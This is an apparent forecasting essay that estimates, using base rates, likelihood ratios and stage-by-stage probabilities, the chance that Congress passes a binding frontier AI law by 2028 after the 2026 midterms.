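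The Democrats' Senate win is weak evidence that voters want a frontier AI law. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) attributed the win to frustration with President Trump. In Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026), Steinhauser, whose group campaigns for AI safeguards, said that people had called the midterms the "AI election" and that 81 percent of voters in the group's poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. Few people would tell a pollster that they oppose safety, so the figure doesn't show how many voters would change their vote over it.

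The leadership contest offers slightly better evidence. While challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, Chris Van Hollen released an AI plan that included mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He needed his colleagues' votes, so the plan is decent evidence of what he thought Democratic senators wanted. He lost (Associated Press, 2026, *Democrats elect Chuck Schumer as next US Senate majority leader*), but senators had many reasons to choose one over the other, so the loss is poor evidence of their views on AI.

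Schumer's victory matters more for the rules of the Senate. Van Hollen had wanted to change how the filibuster works (Stanton, 2026, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*), so the 60-vote requirement is now more likely to survive. Schumer's team includes Mark Warner and Bernie Sanders, who both sponsored AI bills in 2026, and Brian Schatz, the whip, who has called for safety rules. Warner and Sanders have held their posts since 2017, so their places on the team are weak evidence of AI's importance.

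PBS News' *Schumer says Democrats will launch new majority with bills on stock trading* (2026) reported on December 7 that the other opening bills would cover healthcare and tariffs. Leaders open with the bills they most want voters to notice, so this agenda is modest evidence that AI bills will come later. It is weak evidence about the following spring, and even weaker evidence about 2028.

### The proposed select committee

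Several Democrats want a new committee for AI. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico proposed one in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Sen. Gallego of Arizona sent Senate leaders a similar request, listing hearing subjects that included national security, jobs, elections and energy (Office of Sen. Gallego). By November 20, Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). On December 7, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan called for a stronger joint committee of both chambers with "full power to pass laws" and oversee the industry, comparing it to the one Congress set up for nuclear energy in the 1940s (Slotkin, 2026).

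Whether such a committee helps depends mainly on whether it can send bills to the floor. The Senate's select committee on intelligence can, but the House's select committee on China, created in 2023, could only investigate and recommend. A committee with only those powers could even delay a law, since leaders could answer every demand for a vote by pointing to its forthcoming report. A committee that could send bills to the floor would take them away from Commerce, where Maria Cantwell, who has her own framework, will probably be chair. Chairs value control over bills, so a chair's agreement to give it up would be much better evidence of priority than any senator's request for a committee.

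The nuclear precedent is somewhat encouraging. The Senate created a temporary special committee on atomic energy in October 1945, and by August 1946 its chairman, Brien McMahon, had got the Atomic Energy Act signed into law. The act created the joint committee Slotkin admires and a civilian agency to control the technology. However, Congress was acting after Hiroshima, the government already owned the industry, and President Truman wanted a law.

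### The SAFE AI Act outline

On November 19, the day Trahan's office released the summary of her revised bill, Sara Jacobs of California, Celeste Maloy of Utah and Don Beyer of Virginia published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, establish civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a dangerous model, and let states adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

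Under the rule on loud statements, an outline without clauses is mostly evidence of positions. Beyer said that the three were still seeking advice on the text "in coordination with committees of jurisdiction", which is a small sign that they want the bill to advance. Maloy's support is the most informative because she is a Republican and her party's leaders have repeatedly tried to override state laws. She specifically praised the outline for leaving room for Utah. However, some conservatives had already resisted an override. In June, Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

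Two House texts that protect state laws make a House vote more likely and a deal with the White House harder. The administration has wanted an override of state laws since 2025, and agreeing to one is the main thing Democrats have to offer. When Democratic members offered it before, others in their party objected. DLA Piper notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release.

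### The president

Before the midterms, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. He has also resisted calls for AI oversight, a stance Basu summed up as "all gas, no brakes". The pledge is weak evidence because he made it to motivate voters and it covered every subject. His record is a better guide. He vetoed ten bills in his first term, all after Democrats took the House in 2019, but signed hundreds of others in those two years. Republicans controlled the Senate then and kept many bills from reaching him, so he will probably veto more this time.

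Trump's views on AI could also change for reasons unrelated to Congress. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's own warnings meeting resistance in Washington. He listens to some of the people asking for rules, and a company can ask for a law that it would find easy to obey. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Trump might sign a mild bill of this sort with an override of state laws. If it had enforceable duties, it would count as a yes here, even though many safety advocates would regard it as a defeat.

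### Updating and multiplying the stages

The base rate of 15 percent is odds of 0.18. The evidence falls into three groups, and the ratios are again illustrative:

- A ratio of 2 for public alarm since July 2026. The hacking incidents, the insiders' warnings, the companies' requests for rules, the calls for a select committee and the SAFE AI outline all belong here, because the same few events set them off.
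- A ratio of 1.5 for the fact that Thune and Cruz spent effort on a draft. Republican leaders rarely do this on technology bills that go nowhere.
- A ratio of 0.6 for the president's opposition.

The odds rise to 0.32, a probability of 24 percent. The forecast includes no separate ratio for the election because its two effects may roughly cancel out. It makes a vote more likely but leaves Republicans with less credit to gain from a law.

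A second method is to multiply the stages a law would have to pass.

| Stage | Central estimate | Plausible range | Whole forecast across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders in both chambers give floor time to a bill with binding duties | 60% | 40–80% | 18–26% |
| Both chambers then pass the same text | 40% | 20–60% | 16–28% |
| Trump signs it, lets it become law unsigned, or loses an override vote | 55% | 20–80% | 14–27% |
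| If all that fails, a must-pass bill carries the duties into law | 10% | 3–25% | 16–35% |

A stand-alone law has a chance of 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.55, or 13 percent. The must-pass route has a 10 percent chance in the remaining 87 percent of cases, which adds about 9 points, for a total of 22 percent.

Floor time gets only 60 percent because AI has lost out to other business before. In the Senate's last week before the midterms, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only AI action with a plausible chance, and Democrats blocked even that. The president gets 55 percent, which may look high for "Mr. Veto", because a bill that reaches him has already won the support of at least four Republican senators and probably contains something the White House asked for.

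The must-pass route has the widest range, so it influences the total most. Congress will write two defense bills in this period, as well as spending packages, and Trump usually signs them. But in 2025, negotiators dropped both AI proposals that had powerful opponents.

The two methods agree closely, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the same person chose both sets of numbers and knew the first answer when choosing the second.

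Multiplying the stages' probabilities also misses events that would change all of them together. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of an AI disaster that dominates the news for weeks. With a disaster, the stages might be 90, 70 and 80 percent, with 25 percent for the must-pass route, for a total of 63 percent. Without one, they might be 55, 35 and 50 percent, with 7 percent for the must-pass route, for a total of 16 percent. The weighted average is 25 percent. The disaster would probably have to be worse than anything in 2026, since the July hacking incident and November's outages, which the administration said were not a cyberattack, led to many bills but no frontier law.

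So the estimate is about one in four. It is lower for a law that lets the government stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act and the Senate negotiators' September draft both included that power, but it would be among the first provisions dropped in a deal with the White House. If half of the possible laws kept it, the chance of a law with that power would be about 12 percent.

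### Messaging bills after January

Divided government will make floor votes easier to get and less informative. In 2026 Republican leaders had little reason to bring up an AI bill that their own president would reject. In 2027 Democratic leaders may have good reason to, because a veto would give them an issue for the 2028 presidential election. According to Gelman, parties hold votes on doomed bills when they hope to win full control soon, as the Democrats do.

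Suppose the House passes a strict bill on frontier AI, mostly with Democratic votes. An analyst might put the chance of that vote at 95 percent if a law is going to pass by the end of 2028, and 65 percent if it isn't. The ratio of these figures is about 1.5, which would raise the estimated chance of a law from 25 percent to 33 percent. Under unified government, leaders seldom use floor time to embarrass their own president, so the second figure might be 25 percent. The ratio would then be 3.8, and the same vote would raise the estimate from 25 percent to 56 percent.

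The clause on state laws is probably the best sign of which kind of bill the leaders have chosen. Overriding some state rules would annoy the Democrats' allies, so the sponsors would have no reason to do it unless they meant the bill to pass.

A strict AI bill that a Republican introduces in 2027 will be weaker evidence of the sponsor's priorities than the same text was in 2025, because the sponsor will have no control over the schedule and is unlikely to have to live with the result. Republican cosponsorship of a bill that a Democratic chair plans to mark up will be stronger evidence than before, because it could help produce a law.

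### Observations that would move the estimate

Each row starts from 25 percent and considers one event alone.

| Observation | Illustrative ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The White House publishes terms for a frontier law that it would sign, including binding duties | 4 | 57% |
| Cruz, or another senior Commerce Republican, cosponsors a text with binding duties | 2.5 | 45% |
| A committee puts binding duties into its version of the annual defense bill | 2 | 40% |
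| The House passes a strict bill, mostly with Democratic votes | 1.5 | 33% |
| The Senate creates an AI committee that can report bills | 1.5 | 33% |
| The Senate creates an AI committee that can only investigate | 0.9 | 23% |
| Trump threatens to veto a specific bipartisan bill | 0.4 | 12% |
| Neither chamber has marked up a frontier bill by the end of 2027 | 0.4 | 12% |

An analyst shouldn't multiply these ratios together without checking for a shared cause. If the White House published its terms on a Monday and Cruz cosponsored a matching bill that Wednesday, his cosponsorship would add very little evidence beyond the published terms.

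Some of these answers will come early. The Senate could create a select committee in its first weeks, and the committees that write the defense bill normally finish their versions by summer. A forecaster who wrote down a probability for each row in January would have eight results to score by the end of 2028, compared with only one from the main question.
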